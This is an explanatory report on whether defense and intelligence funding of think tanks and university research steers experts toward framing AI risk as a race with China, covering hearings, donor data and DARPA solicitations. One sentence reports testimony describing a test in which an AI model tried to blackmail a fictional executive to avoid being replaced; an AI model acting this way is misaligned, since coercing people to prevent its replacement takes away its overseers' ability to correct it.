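# National-security funding and the framing of AI risk as geopolitical competition

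## The claim that security funding shapes AI risk priorities

Defense departments, intelligence agencies and defense contractors (companies that sell weapons, software or services to a military) fund some of the research that governments draw on when making policy on artificial intelligence (AI). This national-security funding includes grants, contracts, gifts and memberships. A common suspicion is that it leads experts to treat China's progress in AI as the chief danger, and to worry less about AI systems that escape human control or about the harm AI does at home.

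Two witnesses at a congressional hearing in June 2025 illustrate the disagreement. Thomas Mahnken runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank on defense strategy. Mark Beall handles government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and earlier helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. When a congressman asked whether too much attention to safety could slow the United States down, Mahnken answered "Absolutely" and said he worried more that the country would not go fast enough (House Select Committee on China, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Mahnken's *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) says the United States could fail in two ways, by slowing down out of fear until China overtakes it or by letting China take American innovations and data. Beall's written statement (2025) described two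 races, one with China and one toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said the second "cannot be won – only survived."

The contrast between the two men is less exact than it looks, because nobody asked either of them to name the single most serious risk. Later in the same hearing, Mahnken said his "primary concern" was a different risk, that Chinese leaders might overrate their own AI and blunder into a war. The committee had also already framed the hearing as one about an "AI Arms Race" in its announcement, House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025).

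### Funders, recipients and risks

A think tank is a research organization that writes for policymakers and usually lives on donations and contracts. A university center does similar work inside a university. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a prominent one in AI, can cover both subjects in the dispute. In CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, a researcher lists US-China competition and AI safety among her main topics. A federally funded research and development center is closer to the state, because a private body runs it under a long-term agreement to do research for a government agency. The RAND Corporation runs several. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a survey of think-tank funding by the Quincy Institute, which favors military restraint, notes that RAND "works directly for the U.S. government" and receives most of the federal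 money in the survey.

Private foundations, technology companies and foreign governments also pay for this work. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the most important foundation in AI policy. The form of the money also matters. *Our Donors*, the donor page of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), separates restricted project funding from unrestricted support. Project funding pays for one agreed piece of work, while an institution can spend unrestricted money, often called core support, as it likes. It is not obvious which gives a funder more influence. A project grant fixes the topic, but core support covers running costs, and an institution may be more anxious about losing it.

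The risks that experts rank fall into three rough groups. Foreign capability is the danger that a rival state, usually China, overtakes the United States in AI or uses AI against it. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend. Domestic harms are those AI causes within a country, such as surveillance, discrimination, fraud or job loss. All three came up at a congressional hearing in June 2025. One congressman displayed a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager who talked of getting rid of his parents, and another pressed the witnesses about unemployment among young graduates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a test in which the company's model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced.

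Concern about an AI race is harder to classify, because a count of how often experts mention the race would group together people who fear different things. Mahnken fears losing the race. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), argues that racing is itself dangerous, because hurry leaves less time for safety work and because a state that expects a rival to gain lasting dominance has a motive for preventive war.

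### Framing and ranking

Race framing means presenting AI policy mainly as a contest that one country must win against a rival. A risk ranking is the order of importance an expert gives to different AI risks, either stated in a survey or implied in the expert's publications. Race framing often accompanies a particular risk ranking, but either can occur without the other.

In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, published in May, Beall (2025) told an audience of technologists and policymakers that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches capable humans at every kind of mental work) "matters more than competition with China." Yet the talk is also full of the language of competition. Beall wanted America to "dominate," to tighten export controls and to get AI to soldiers faster. He also wanted alignment research funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

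His wording also shifted with the audience. In the talk he called for an "AGI treaty" and said that a "grand bargain" with China was probably necessary. In his written testimony a few weeks later, he said the country "may need" a treaty. Speaking to the committee in person, he proposed "a narrow dialogue" and did not use the word "treaty." A witness before a committee on competition with China has reason enough to choose his words carefully, whoever funds him. An April 2026 news article about a House roundtable, republished as Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), gives Beall one sentence, in which he warns that the country could lose its competitive edge. Anyone who knew him only from that article would group him with Mahnken.

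There is a logical route, too, from fear of misalignment to advice to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out the racers' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 for us, 3 for rival | 0 for us, 4 for rival |
| We race | 4 for us, 0 for rival | 2 for us, 2 for rival |

Only the order of the numbers matters. A country does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 against 3 if the rival holds back, 2 against 0 if it races), although both sides would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the worst danger can accept this table and, with regret, tell their own government to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the table, arguing that a race endangers the winner as well and that one country's restraint can change what its rival does. Clark (2025) takes a milder, mixed position in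 *Testimony of Jack Clark*, that winning the race is "necessary but not sufficient," since the country also has to get safety right.

Some people do rank China first among AI risks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has no research grant to protect, said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news article reproduced by Senator Jim Banks' office.

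### Four links between money and ranking

The suspicion about funding is really a chain of four claims, any of which can fail while the others hold:

1. National-security money reaches the experts who write about AI risk.
2. The funder prefers one ranking of the risks to another.
3. The money changes what experts say, or selects which experts get to say it.
4. The result differs from what the experts would have said without the money.

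Mahnken's institute, CSBA, publishes the names of its sponsors over the past five years. They include Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, several offices of the US Secretary of Defense and the defense ministries of Japan, Taiwan and Britain, along with foundations such as the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The list doesn't give amounts or purposes, so it doesn't show whether any of this money paid for work on AI.

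The sponsors' preferences about AI are much less clear. Several of them build warships. A shipbuilder gains if Congress worries about China, but it has no evident stake in whether Congress also worries about misalignment. Armed forces that buy AI have reasons to want it to work as intended. Beall asked Congress for, among other things, a classified program to measure loss-of-control and weaponization risks, which a defense department could reasonably fund. Defense funders may not all want the China threat ranked at the top and misalignment near the bottom.

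Funding might shape what people hear by changing what a writer says or by supporting a writer who already says it. Suppose a bicycle shop sponsors a newspaper columnist who writes about commuting, and the column recommends cycling. If the columnist used to praise the bus and changed after the payments began, this is an influence effect, in which the funding changed the columnist's opinion, or at least the output. If the shop read several columnists and sponsored the one who already cycled, it is a selection effect, and the columnist can truthfully say that the shop never changed a word. Readers see the same sponsored column either way, so to tell the cases apart they would want to know what the columnist wrote before the sponsorship and what happened after it ended.

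An analyst may avoid a topic or soften a conclusion because a funder might object, which is self-censorship. Funders may also decide which views get a hearing by choosing whom to pay, which is perspective filtering. Neither requires an explicit order. There is at least a hint of filtering in CSBA's appeal for donations, *Support the Analysis that Informs U.S. Defense Strategy*, which describes sponsors as sharing the institute's commitment to "a long-term perspective on strategic competition and conflict."

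Statistics on funding have the same problem, since a think tank that softened its views to please a donor and one that a donor picked for its views would look identical in the data. In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023), Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute studied think tanks in the debate over US arms for Ukraine. He found defense-sector money at 21 of the 27 whose donors he could identify, and a "clear correlation" between such funding and the positions they took. His study doesn't cover AI, but the same problem applies to data on funding and AI policy.

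Whether security funding shapes priorities depends on what would have happened without it. Mahnken told the committee that his first job in defense was on export controls. He might well say the same things about China if CSBA were funded entirely by foundation grants, in which case the security funding did not change what he says. It could still have changed what Congress hears, because Congress mostly invites analysts who have a salary and an institute to testify, rather than equally able ones who lack them. The cases with and without funding therefore have to be compared both for the individual expert and for the whole body of advice.

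### The race in US policy since 2017

Experts also write in a setting that has changed under them, and a shift toward China in their work may follow policy more closely than it follows any grant. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. (Transformer, an online publication about AI, is itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.)

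Congress responded the next year by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other thirteen included senior executives from Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft. The preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* quotes the legal mandate, which was to advance AI so as to "address the national security and defense needs of the United States."

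The commissioners approved NSCAI's *Final Report* on March 1, 2021, and the trade publication Inside Defense observed that most of the findings came "through the lens of competition with China." The executive summary calls for armed forces ready to use AI by 2025, non-defense research spending that doubles each year to reach $32 billion by 2026, and a White House technology council under the vice president. The commissioners wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They also did not want a complete break with China, and Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that they thought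 the United States could compete without ending joint research.

Half of the sixteen chapters in NSCAI's outline are under the heading "Winning the Technology Competition." One chapter covers the reliability of AI systems and another covers privacy and civil liberties, so the commissioners did not ignore other risks. But their main argument for reliability in the executive summary is that without it, leaders will not adopt AI and Congress will not fund it. The summary does not mention systems that pursue goals of their own. Donor influence is not needed to explain these priorities, since Congress had already partly set them by asking the fifteen commissioners about national security.

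Congress had already adopted some of the commission's recommendations before the final report appeared. When the commission closed in October 2021, its leaders continued its work through a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, described that succession as part of a wider pattern in which industry and national-security figures use the AI race as an argument against regulation. This charge concerns how people use the argument, and it could be true even if no expert changed what they wrote to suit a funder.

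In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Two years later a congressional commission on US-China relations recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. The race framing had remained, but the policy it supported had changed. Biden's officials had used the race to justify keeping chips from China, while the Action Plan sought to win it by spreading American hardware and software as widely as possible and removing regulation at home.

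Chip controls remained in force in 2026 but had gaps. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that June, Feith (2026) cited reports of smuggling and loopholes, and a package of bills meant to strengthen the controls. The US and Chinese governments had agreed in May to hold formal talks on AI governance. Bessent said the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead."

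## How much defense and intelligence money reaches think tanks

Think tanks in the United States do not have to name their donors, so estimates of how much defense money they take depend on what they choose to publish. The Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker, a database launched in 2025, is the fullest attempt to compile this information. It covers money from foreign governments, the US government and defense contractors since 2019.

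The Quincy Institute has its own position in the debate. In the brief that introduced the tracker, Quincy said it chose these three kinds of donor partly because it aims to "expose the dangerous consequences of an overly militarized American foreign policy." George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Charles Koch Foundation were among Quincy's first backers in 2019. The tracker leaves out private foundations like these, as well as individual donors. Quincy's researchers say they lacked the resources to cover everyone. Readers therefore cannot use the tracker to compare defense money with foundation money, which matters a good deal in AI policy.

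### How Quincy counts the money

The researchers began with a list of the 50 most influential think tanks from Academic Influence, which ranks institutions partly by how often scholars cite them. They replaced the foreign think tanks with American ones that work on foreign policy, including Mahnken's CSBA. Then they went through annual reports and donor pages and invited every think tank to add information.

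The Pentagon has more than 10,000 contractors, so Quincy counts only nine selected companies and the 100 largest defense companies by revenue, as ranked each year by the trade publication Defense News. According to the Think Tank Funding Tracker's *About* page, the nine are McKinsey, IBM, Palantir, Boston Consulting Group, Deloitte, General Atomics, Merck, Accenture and the missile maker MBDA. Quincy added them because they reportedly hold classified or intelligence contracts, or because they give a lot to think tanks.

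Several of these Pentagon contractors, such as the drugmaker Merck, do most of their business outside defense. Contractors' donations in the Think Tank Funding Tracker's *All Donors* table add up to about $44.5 million since 2019. Roughly $6.2 million of that, or about a seventh, came from Merck, IBM and the four consulting and accounting firms, which few people would think of as part of the arms industry.

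Most think tanks publish donations as ranges instead of exact amounts, and Quincy counts the bottom of each range. For example, CSIS's *Corporations* donor page lists Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX, General Dynamics and General Atomics under "$250,000 and up." Quincy's method counts $250,000 for each of the five, or $1.25 million in total. The true sum could be that or several times as much, because the top range has no upper limit.

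A think tank that names its donors but not the amounts they gave adds nothing to Quincy's totals. CSBA does this, which is presumably why Quincy's table lists $0 for the shipbuilder Austal USA, one of CSBA's sponsors. Quincy also ignores leaks and investigative journalism, even when they prove a donation was made. Its totals are therefore minimums, and nobody knows how much higher the true figures are.

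### The totals

Between 2019 and 2023, the contractors on the list gave at least $34.7 million to the 50 think tanks. Northrop Grumman gave the most, $5.6 million, ahead of Lockheed Martin with $2.6 million and Mitsubishi with $2.1 million. Three think tanks received 60 percent of the money. The Atlantic Council, a large foreign-policy think tank in Washington, received $10.2 million. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which specializes in defense and has a substantial AI program, received $6.6 million, and CSIS received $4.1 million.

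Contractors gave the 50 think tanks about $7 million a year, less than Lockheed Martin alone spends on lobbying. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, puts Lockheed's 2025 lobbying spending at $11.7 million, while the news outlet NOTUS puts it at more than $15.6 million. Foreign governments gave the same think tanks over $110 million in the five years, about three times as much as the contractors. Some of that is also defense money, because Quincy counts donations from foreign defense ministries as government donations.

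In its latest update, in March 2026, Quincy extended the list to 75 think tanks. The Quincy Institute's press release, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, reports $7 million from contractors in 2024. That is about the same as the earlier yearly average for 50 think tanks, so there is no sign of a jump in giving, at least to the think tanks that publish their donors. The table below compares the 2024 figures with the older ones and the running totals on the home page of the Think Tank Funding Tracker (2026).

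| Minimum from contractors, $ million | 2019–2023 | 2024 | Running total since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | 10.2 | 2.53 | 12.8 |
| CNAS | 6.6 | 1.42 | 8.1 |
| CSIS | 4.1 | under 0.63 | 6.2 |

The figures in the CSIS row are inconsistent. Quincy ranked the Aspen Institute third for 2024 with $625,000, so CSIS must have received less than that, yet CSIS's running total rose by about $2.1 million. The difference presumably comes from corrections or from donations in another year. The columns roughly agree for the other two rows.

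The press release also goes beyond the data by suggesting that the funding "might explain" why so many think tanks backed the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Quincy's researchers were more careful in the earlier brief, writing that donors could be seeking out institutions that already agree with them and that none of their data "implies any sort of causation."

### RAND and the intelligence agencies

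The US government paid think tanks far more than contractors gave them. Quincy counted at least $1.49 billion in government payments from 2019 to 2023, of which $1.4 billion went to RAND. The other 49 think tanks received about $90 million in total, and more than half of them took no federal money.

At least $766 million of the $1.74 billion that RAND has received from the government since 2019 must have come from departments other than Defense, because the updated donor table shows only $971.5 million from the Department of Defense to all the think tanks together. Quincy's brief nevertheless treats the whole RAND figure as defense money. The next largest sources in the table are the Department of Health and Human Services, with $373 million, and the Department of Homeland Security, with $339 million.

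Unlike the other large recipients, RAND does not accept project sponsorship or philanthropic gifts from companies, or parts of companies, whose main business is supplying the US military. Quincy nevertheless lists $1 million from "Pentagon contractors" to RAND. That money would be consistent with the rule if it came from firms such as the consultancies, which sell to the Pentagon without depending on it. RAND reports more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors on its page *How We're Funded*, and says it uses philanthropic money for questions too big or too new for its clients. A RAND analyst's work on AI might be paid for by the Air Force, a health agency or a foundation, and readers cannot tell which from RAND's total funding.

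The public record supports the claim that defense departments fund think tanks heavily, but it shows little money from intelligence agencies. Quincy's table has a single line for them, $351,010 since 2019, which is about 0.02 percent of the federal money in the table. The real figure could well be higher. CSIS's donor page, *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government*, has one entry for the "Government of the United States," at $250,000 and up, so readers can't tell whether an intelligence agency paid part of that. CSBA names individual offices, including the Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition for the Secretary of Defense, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has funded AI research for decades.

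### Palantir, Anduril and the AI companies

Two newer companies, Palantir and Anduril, have a more direct interest in what experts say about AI than the older contractors, which build aircraft, missiles and ships. Palantir sells data-analysis software, including the system behind Maven, which the US military uses to find targets. Anduril makes drones and other autonomous weapons. Toh and Ayoub found that both companies had increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors, and that both promote AI as the difference between winning and losing a war.

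Palantir and Anduril look like minor donors in Quincy's tracker. Since 2019 Palantir has given at least $1,025,000 to the think tanks on Quincy's list, and Anduril $50,000. But Palantir's largest known gifts went to the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute, which Quincy did not count. Moore (2025), in *Palantir Gives Millions to Reagan Library as Its Defense Contracts Skyrocket*, reported for the investigative site Sludge that the company has given the foundation over $5 million since 2023. The foundation supports the former president's library in California and runs a policy institute in Washington and a yearly defense forum. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, sits on the foundation's board.

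Nearly $1.7 million of this arrived in March 2025, and Palantir reported another $50,000 that December. Palantir's filing is public only because companies that lobby the federal government must disclose gifts to presidential library foundations, though not gifts to think tanks in general. The Reagan Foundation told NOTUS for *Presidential Libraries Are Black Boxes* (2026) that it publishes no donor list because the law does not require one. The lobbying rule does not always work, either. Lockheed Martin reported a $200,000 gift from October 2025 only after NOTUS asked why there was no filing.

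So Palantir gave one recipient about five times as much as it is known to have given all the think tanks in Quincy's tracker combined. If Palantir had given the same money to an institute not attached to a presidential library, the public might never have learned of it.

It is less clear what the money paid for. GE Aerospace, which gave the foundation $475,000 in 2025, said the money went to the defense forum and a scholarship program. Some of Palantir's money may likewise have paid for a stage and a dinner. That would let the company meet generals and members of Congress without funding any research.

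The Reagan Foundation thanks some supporters by name but doesn't give amounts. Its *Our Supporters* page lists Palantir as a "major partner" of the Washington institute and Anduril as a gold member of the institute's defense center. The center's silver members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI, which labels data for training AI systems.

Quincy's tracker leaves out several AI companies that sell to the military, a gap that matters more for AI than for any other subject. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In July 2025 it chose OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototype AI agents for military use. None of these companies appears in Quincy's donor table, yet CSIS alone lists Amazon at $250,000 or more, and Google, Microsoft and Oracle at between $100,000 and $249,999 each. These companies have many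 other reasons to support a think tank, from taxes to copyright, so it would be odd to count every dollar as defense money. But anyone using the tracker to find which military suppliers fund work on AI would miss several of the largest.

### What the money pays for

Even a complete list of donors and amounts would not show whether the money reaches the people who write about AI. CSIS, for example, has experts on energy, global health and missile defense as well as technology. Its donor lists do not separate project money from core support, so a $250,000 gift from Northrop Grumman might pay for a missile study or for general expenses such as rent.

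Fuller disclosure is possible. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank on international security, lists the purpose of each gift in its *2019 Donor List* (2022), with entries such as "East Asia" and "General Support." If CNAS and the Atlantic Council did the same, their lists would show how much contractors give for work on AI, though not how much general support is spent on it.

So far the evidence on AI comes from individual cases, and the best of them involves Palantir, which sells AI. According to *Working the Refs*, a February 2025 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a group that monitors technology companies, Palantir sponsored an Atlantic Council commission on how the Pentagon adopts new technology, and a Palantir executive served on it. The commission's final report, published in January 2024, recommended fewer bureaucratic barriers for technology companies and asked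 Congress for $250 million to scale up technologies for deterring China. Palantir had therefore helped fund a report that favored buying more of the kind of technology it sells.

Palantir has set up its own foundation, which held its first conference, on AI in warfare, in May 2024. In the first issue of the foundation's journal, Jacob Helberg, a Palantir adviser, called AI "the pivotal technology in U.S.-China competition." Palantir clearly paid for both the conference and the journal. The foundation also sponsors CSBA, an independent institute, but the amount it gives is not disclosed.

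The share of a think tank's budget that comes from contractors is also unknown. Freeman, who built the tracker with Nick Cleveland-Stout, concluded in an earlier study that voluntary disclosure made it impossible to work out. It is sometimes possible to estimate a rough minimum. The Council on Foreign Relations reported revenue of $107 million in 2023, and the tracker shows at least $2.4 million from contractors since 2019, or about $400,000 a year, which is under half of one percent of that revenue. But the council puts every corporate member that pays $100,000 or more in the same top category, so a gift of $10 million would look the same as one of $100,000. A share of the whole budget could also be misleading, because a contractor that provides one percent of an institution's funding might provide half the funding for a small program on military AI.

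### Think tanks that name nobody

In Quincy's first survey, 18 of the 50 think tanks disclosed essentially nothing about their donors. In the 2026 update, 30 of 75 did the same. The 30 include the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, both prominent advocates of a hard line on national security. Outsiders know that Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman give to AEI because a moderator at an AEI event thanked them for their "philanthropic support." But nondisclosure doesn't prove that a think tank takes contractors' money. The America First Policy Institute, another of the 30, told Responsible Statecraft for *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* that it takes no money from corporations or governments. The Heritage Foundation, which does not publish its corporate donors, says it used to accept defense-industry money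 and now refuses it.

Quincy rates think tanks' donor disclosure on a scale of up to five stars. A think tank gets one star for publishing a donor list, one for updating it every year and one for having no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more. It gets two more for listing exact donation amounts, or one more for sorting donations into at least four ranges. Of the original 50 think tanks, nine scored four or five, including CSIS, CNAS and Quincy itself, and 23 scored one to three.

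A transparency score doesn't measure how much defense money an institution takes. CNAS and CSIS are second and third in the contractor table largely because they disclose enough about their funding for Quincy to count it. An institute that hid the same donations would score zero and appear to have received none. Any comparison between "funded" and "unfunded" think tanks therefore has to exclude institutes that don't disclose their donors, or it will count some contractor-funded institutes as unfunded.

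Anonymous gifts are less of a problem at some think tanks because they limit who can give anonymously. Brookings Institution's *Honor Roll 2025 Fiscal Year* (2026) lists an anonymous donor of $2 million or more. Brookings says it does not grant anonymity to companies or governments, so if it follows that policy, the donor is a foundation or a private person. CNAS has a similar policy and allows only individuals to remain anonymous.

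### Disclosure to Congress

The House of Representatives' Truth in Testimony rule requires witnesses from outside government to disclose some of their funding. The *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019) covers federal grants and contracts related to the hearing's subject that the witness or the witness's organization has received. The rule also covers payments from foreign governments, but it does not require witnesses to name corporate donors. A witness like Mahnken would have to report a Pentagon contract for work on the hearing's topic, but would not have to name Lockheed Martin as a donor.

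Some witnesses volunteer more. When Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute testified in 2023 on Replicator, a Pentagon program to field large numbers of autonomous drones, he listed Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics as funders. Others report very little. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that no Atlantic Council witness had listed any federal grants or contracts, although the council's annual report named six US government offices as major donors, including every military branch. The witnesses may have complied with the rule, if none of that money related to their hearings. Witnesses can also avoid the question by testifying in a personal capacity, and the Senate has no such disclosure form.

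Quincy found that 79 percent of the think-tank witnesses who appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024 came from organizations that take money from the largest contractors, and that 34 percent came from think tanks that disclose no donors. These groups shouldn't overlap if the count relied on published donor lists, but the shares add up to more than 100 percent. Perhaps the 79 percent refers only to witnesses whose institutions publish their donors, in which case the known share among all think-tank witnesses is about half.

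Members of Congress have proposed stricter disclosure laws, but their concern is foreign funding. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *Think Tank Transparency Act* in 2022 and reintroduced it in 2023. It would require think tanks to report foreign gifts of $10,000 or more to the Attorney General within 90 days, along with any conditions attached. They would also have to hand over their contracts with foreign donors and the resulting research. This would reveal far more than any current donor list, and it would cover allied defense ministries such as the Japanese and British ones that sponsor CSBA.

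It would not cover an American arms manufacturer or the Pentagon. The newest proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026), would not cover them either, because it also concerns only foreign contributions. A House committee sent it to the full chamber in August. Quincy has asked Congress for a broader law requiring nonprofits that try to influence policy to name every corporate and government donor above $10,000, domestic or foreign.

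## How defense grants steer university AI research

Universities also take defense money for AI. Their grants are better documented than gifts to think tanks because military agencies publish descriptions of the research they want. In January 2026, the department that oversees those agencies also issued an official statement of how it weighs the risks.

The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memo dated January 9. Under the heading "Speed Wins," Secretary Pete Hegseth told military leaders to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Just before that sentence, he describes military AI as a race, and just after it he orders the department's AI office to measure how quickly the strategy's main projects put new systems into use.

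Hegseth doesn't define alignment. Elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" to describe plans that agree with White House policy, so he may have meant poor coordination as well as AI systems with the wrong goals. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, took the sentence as a sign that the department tolerates more risk than Congress does. The rest of the memo supports that reading, since Hegseth wants to remove "blockers" in testing and certification and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law.

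Funders seldom rank risks this openly. Hegseth ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which differs slightly from the ranking that critics of defense funding have in mind. He wrote about adversaries and an "AI arms race" but never named China.

The memo is also about the systems the military uses, and it mentions neither universities nor basic research. It is most likely to affect university research through DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, because Hegseth addressed it to the heads of defense agencies. A companion memo issued the same day placed DARPA under a single chief technology officer, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The firm's lawyers expected the new directives to appear in solicitations and in the criteria for judging bids.

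### From solicitation to renewal

A grant begins with a solicitation, a public call for proposals. Many calls are for one program. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, for example, is for research on large groups of AI agents (software that acts on its own toward a goal) that can work together without a central controller. Other calls are much more open. DARPA's Strategic Technology Office has invited ideas on topics outside its current programs.

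The solicitation includes a problem statement, which explains what existing technology cannot do and why the military needs that capability. For DICE, the problem is that centrally controlled groups of agents are small and fragile, while the military wants groups that can carry out long missions despite enemy interference. The funder has the most control over the subject through the problem statement, because researchers who want the money must propose a solution to a problem the funder has chosen.

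DARPA issued its call for proposals, *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), on April 7. Researchers had until April 30 to send an abstract and until June 16 to send the full proposal. Ten weeks is not long to start a new line of research, so people already working on the subject have an advantage. Others can redescribe work they already wanted to do, and those who object to military research can choose not to apply. The applicants therefore differ from AI researchers in general before the agency chooses among them, even if no one has changed their mind about AI risk.

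The agency then chooses which proposals to fund, which is plainly perspective filtering. Rejected researchers keep their opinions but may lack the staff and computing power to do research based on them. In *DARPA's New BAA Offers Up to $5M for AI and Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, Jared Klein (2026) reports that awards under a 2026 call from DARPA's Information Innovation Office range from $500,000 to $5 million, which are large sums for a university laboratory.

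When a grant ends, the researcher often has to apply for another, sometimes under a new edition of the same call. Results from the first grant help with the second application, and students who trained on the project may later apply for grants themselves. If defense funding changes what researchers care about, it probably does so slowly, over several rounds of grants.

### Sixteen years of calls for proposals

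Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied what the Defense Department has asked academics to do. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants website and kept the 9,292 that came from the department. Keeping only PDFs left 7,187 documents, dating from late 2007 to late 2023.

There were too many documents to read closely, so the three used software to decide what to read. They searched a database for words such as "AI." A clustering program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year, which revealed programs that the department reissues regularly. They also built a topic model, which sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together, and set it to find 40 topics. Then they read and interpreted a selection. They describe their analysis as "indicative" and did not try to measure how common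 any feature was.

Widder and colleagues mainly criticize the idea of basic research, meaning research with no particular use in view. Some academics who would refuse to work on weapons accept military money for basic research, and Widder and colleagues argue that calling the work basic lets these academics avoid thinking about what it is for. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship offers money for "blue sky" research without applications in mind, but it also requires the research to relate to "long-term national security needs" and lists training students for the defense workforce among its aims. In an Army call for basic research on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, officials noted that the results could help artillery find targets.

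Basic research gets at most about 2.5 percent of the military's research and development budget. Widder and colleagues report that basic and applied research together get less than 10 percent, and that basic research gets about a third as much as applied. Defense money can still matter a great deal to a university. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading center for AI, gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department. By default, the university requires that researchers be free to publish defense-funded work, though it allows exceptions. The department influences research there more by choosing which questions to fund than by approving results for publication.

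Widder and colleagues also identified a recurring formula they call "one small problem." Officials praise a technique, admit that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offer money to close the gap. In 2021, for instance, officials credited reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, with "dramatic success" at games like chess and Go, but doubted that it would carry over to practical problems. Officials treat a technique's failures as a reason to spend more on it and don't discuss whether the military should use it at all.

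The grant calls changed substantially over the years. In 2017 and 2018, officials were skeptical of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. They complained of its "crippling fragility," and in several calls they barred applicants from using it. By about 2020 they had dropped this skepticism. The faculty fellowship's neuroscience topic was about helping soldiers cope with sleep loss and recover from brain injuries in 2016, but in later years it was largely about using knowledge of the brain to design AI.

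Officials at Minerva, the Defense Department's program for social science, also described AI development as a race. In a 2020 call for proposals, they wrote that, whether or not AI brings power, "the world finds itself in a race to develop and deploy these technologies." They took the race as given, although social scientists might reasonably want to investigate whether it exists.

Widder and colleagues drew their DARPA examples from 101 results of a search for "AI." In 2010 the agency wanted a smart camera for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and predict what would happen next. One diagram shows a boy carrying an object toward a soldier and the software's prediction that he will hand it over. In 2019 DARPA's Strategic Technology Office asked for technology to give the military "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance,"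 and said "peer competitors" were challenging the United States.

### What the calls leave unproved

These documents are good evidence of what defense officials wanted and, in places, of how they saw the world, but much weaker evidence of what researchers think. Widder and colleagues did not study who won the grants, what the winners published, or how anyone ranked the risks of AI. A computer scientist could take DARPA's money for a smart camera and still believe that misalignment is the greatest danger of the century. The DARPA examples also can't show how common battlefield language is, because Widder and colleagues chose calls that mentioned both AI and its use in battle.

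Universities also influenced the department. Methods appeared in its funding calls soon after they became fashionable in academic papers. In 2013, officials revising a Minerva call changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation," the name of a then-popular algorithm. Widder and colleagues call this two-way influence "mutual enlistment." The term fits their evidence well, but it makes it harder to say who was steering whom.

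The paper itself is a small piece of contrary evidence. The military pays for part of Gururaja's other work, and this did not stop him from helping to write a sharp attack on military funding. One case doesn't prove much, and a graduate student at another university might be more cautious. (Self-censorship is hard to detect precisely because it leaves nothing to read.)

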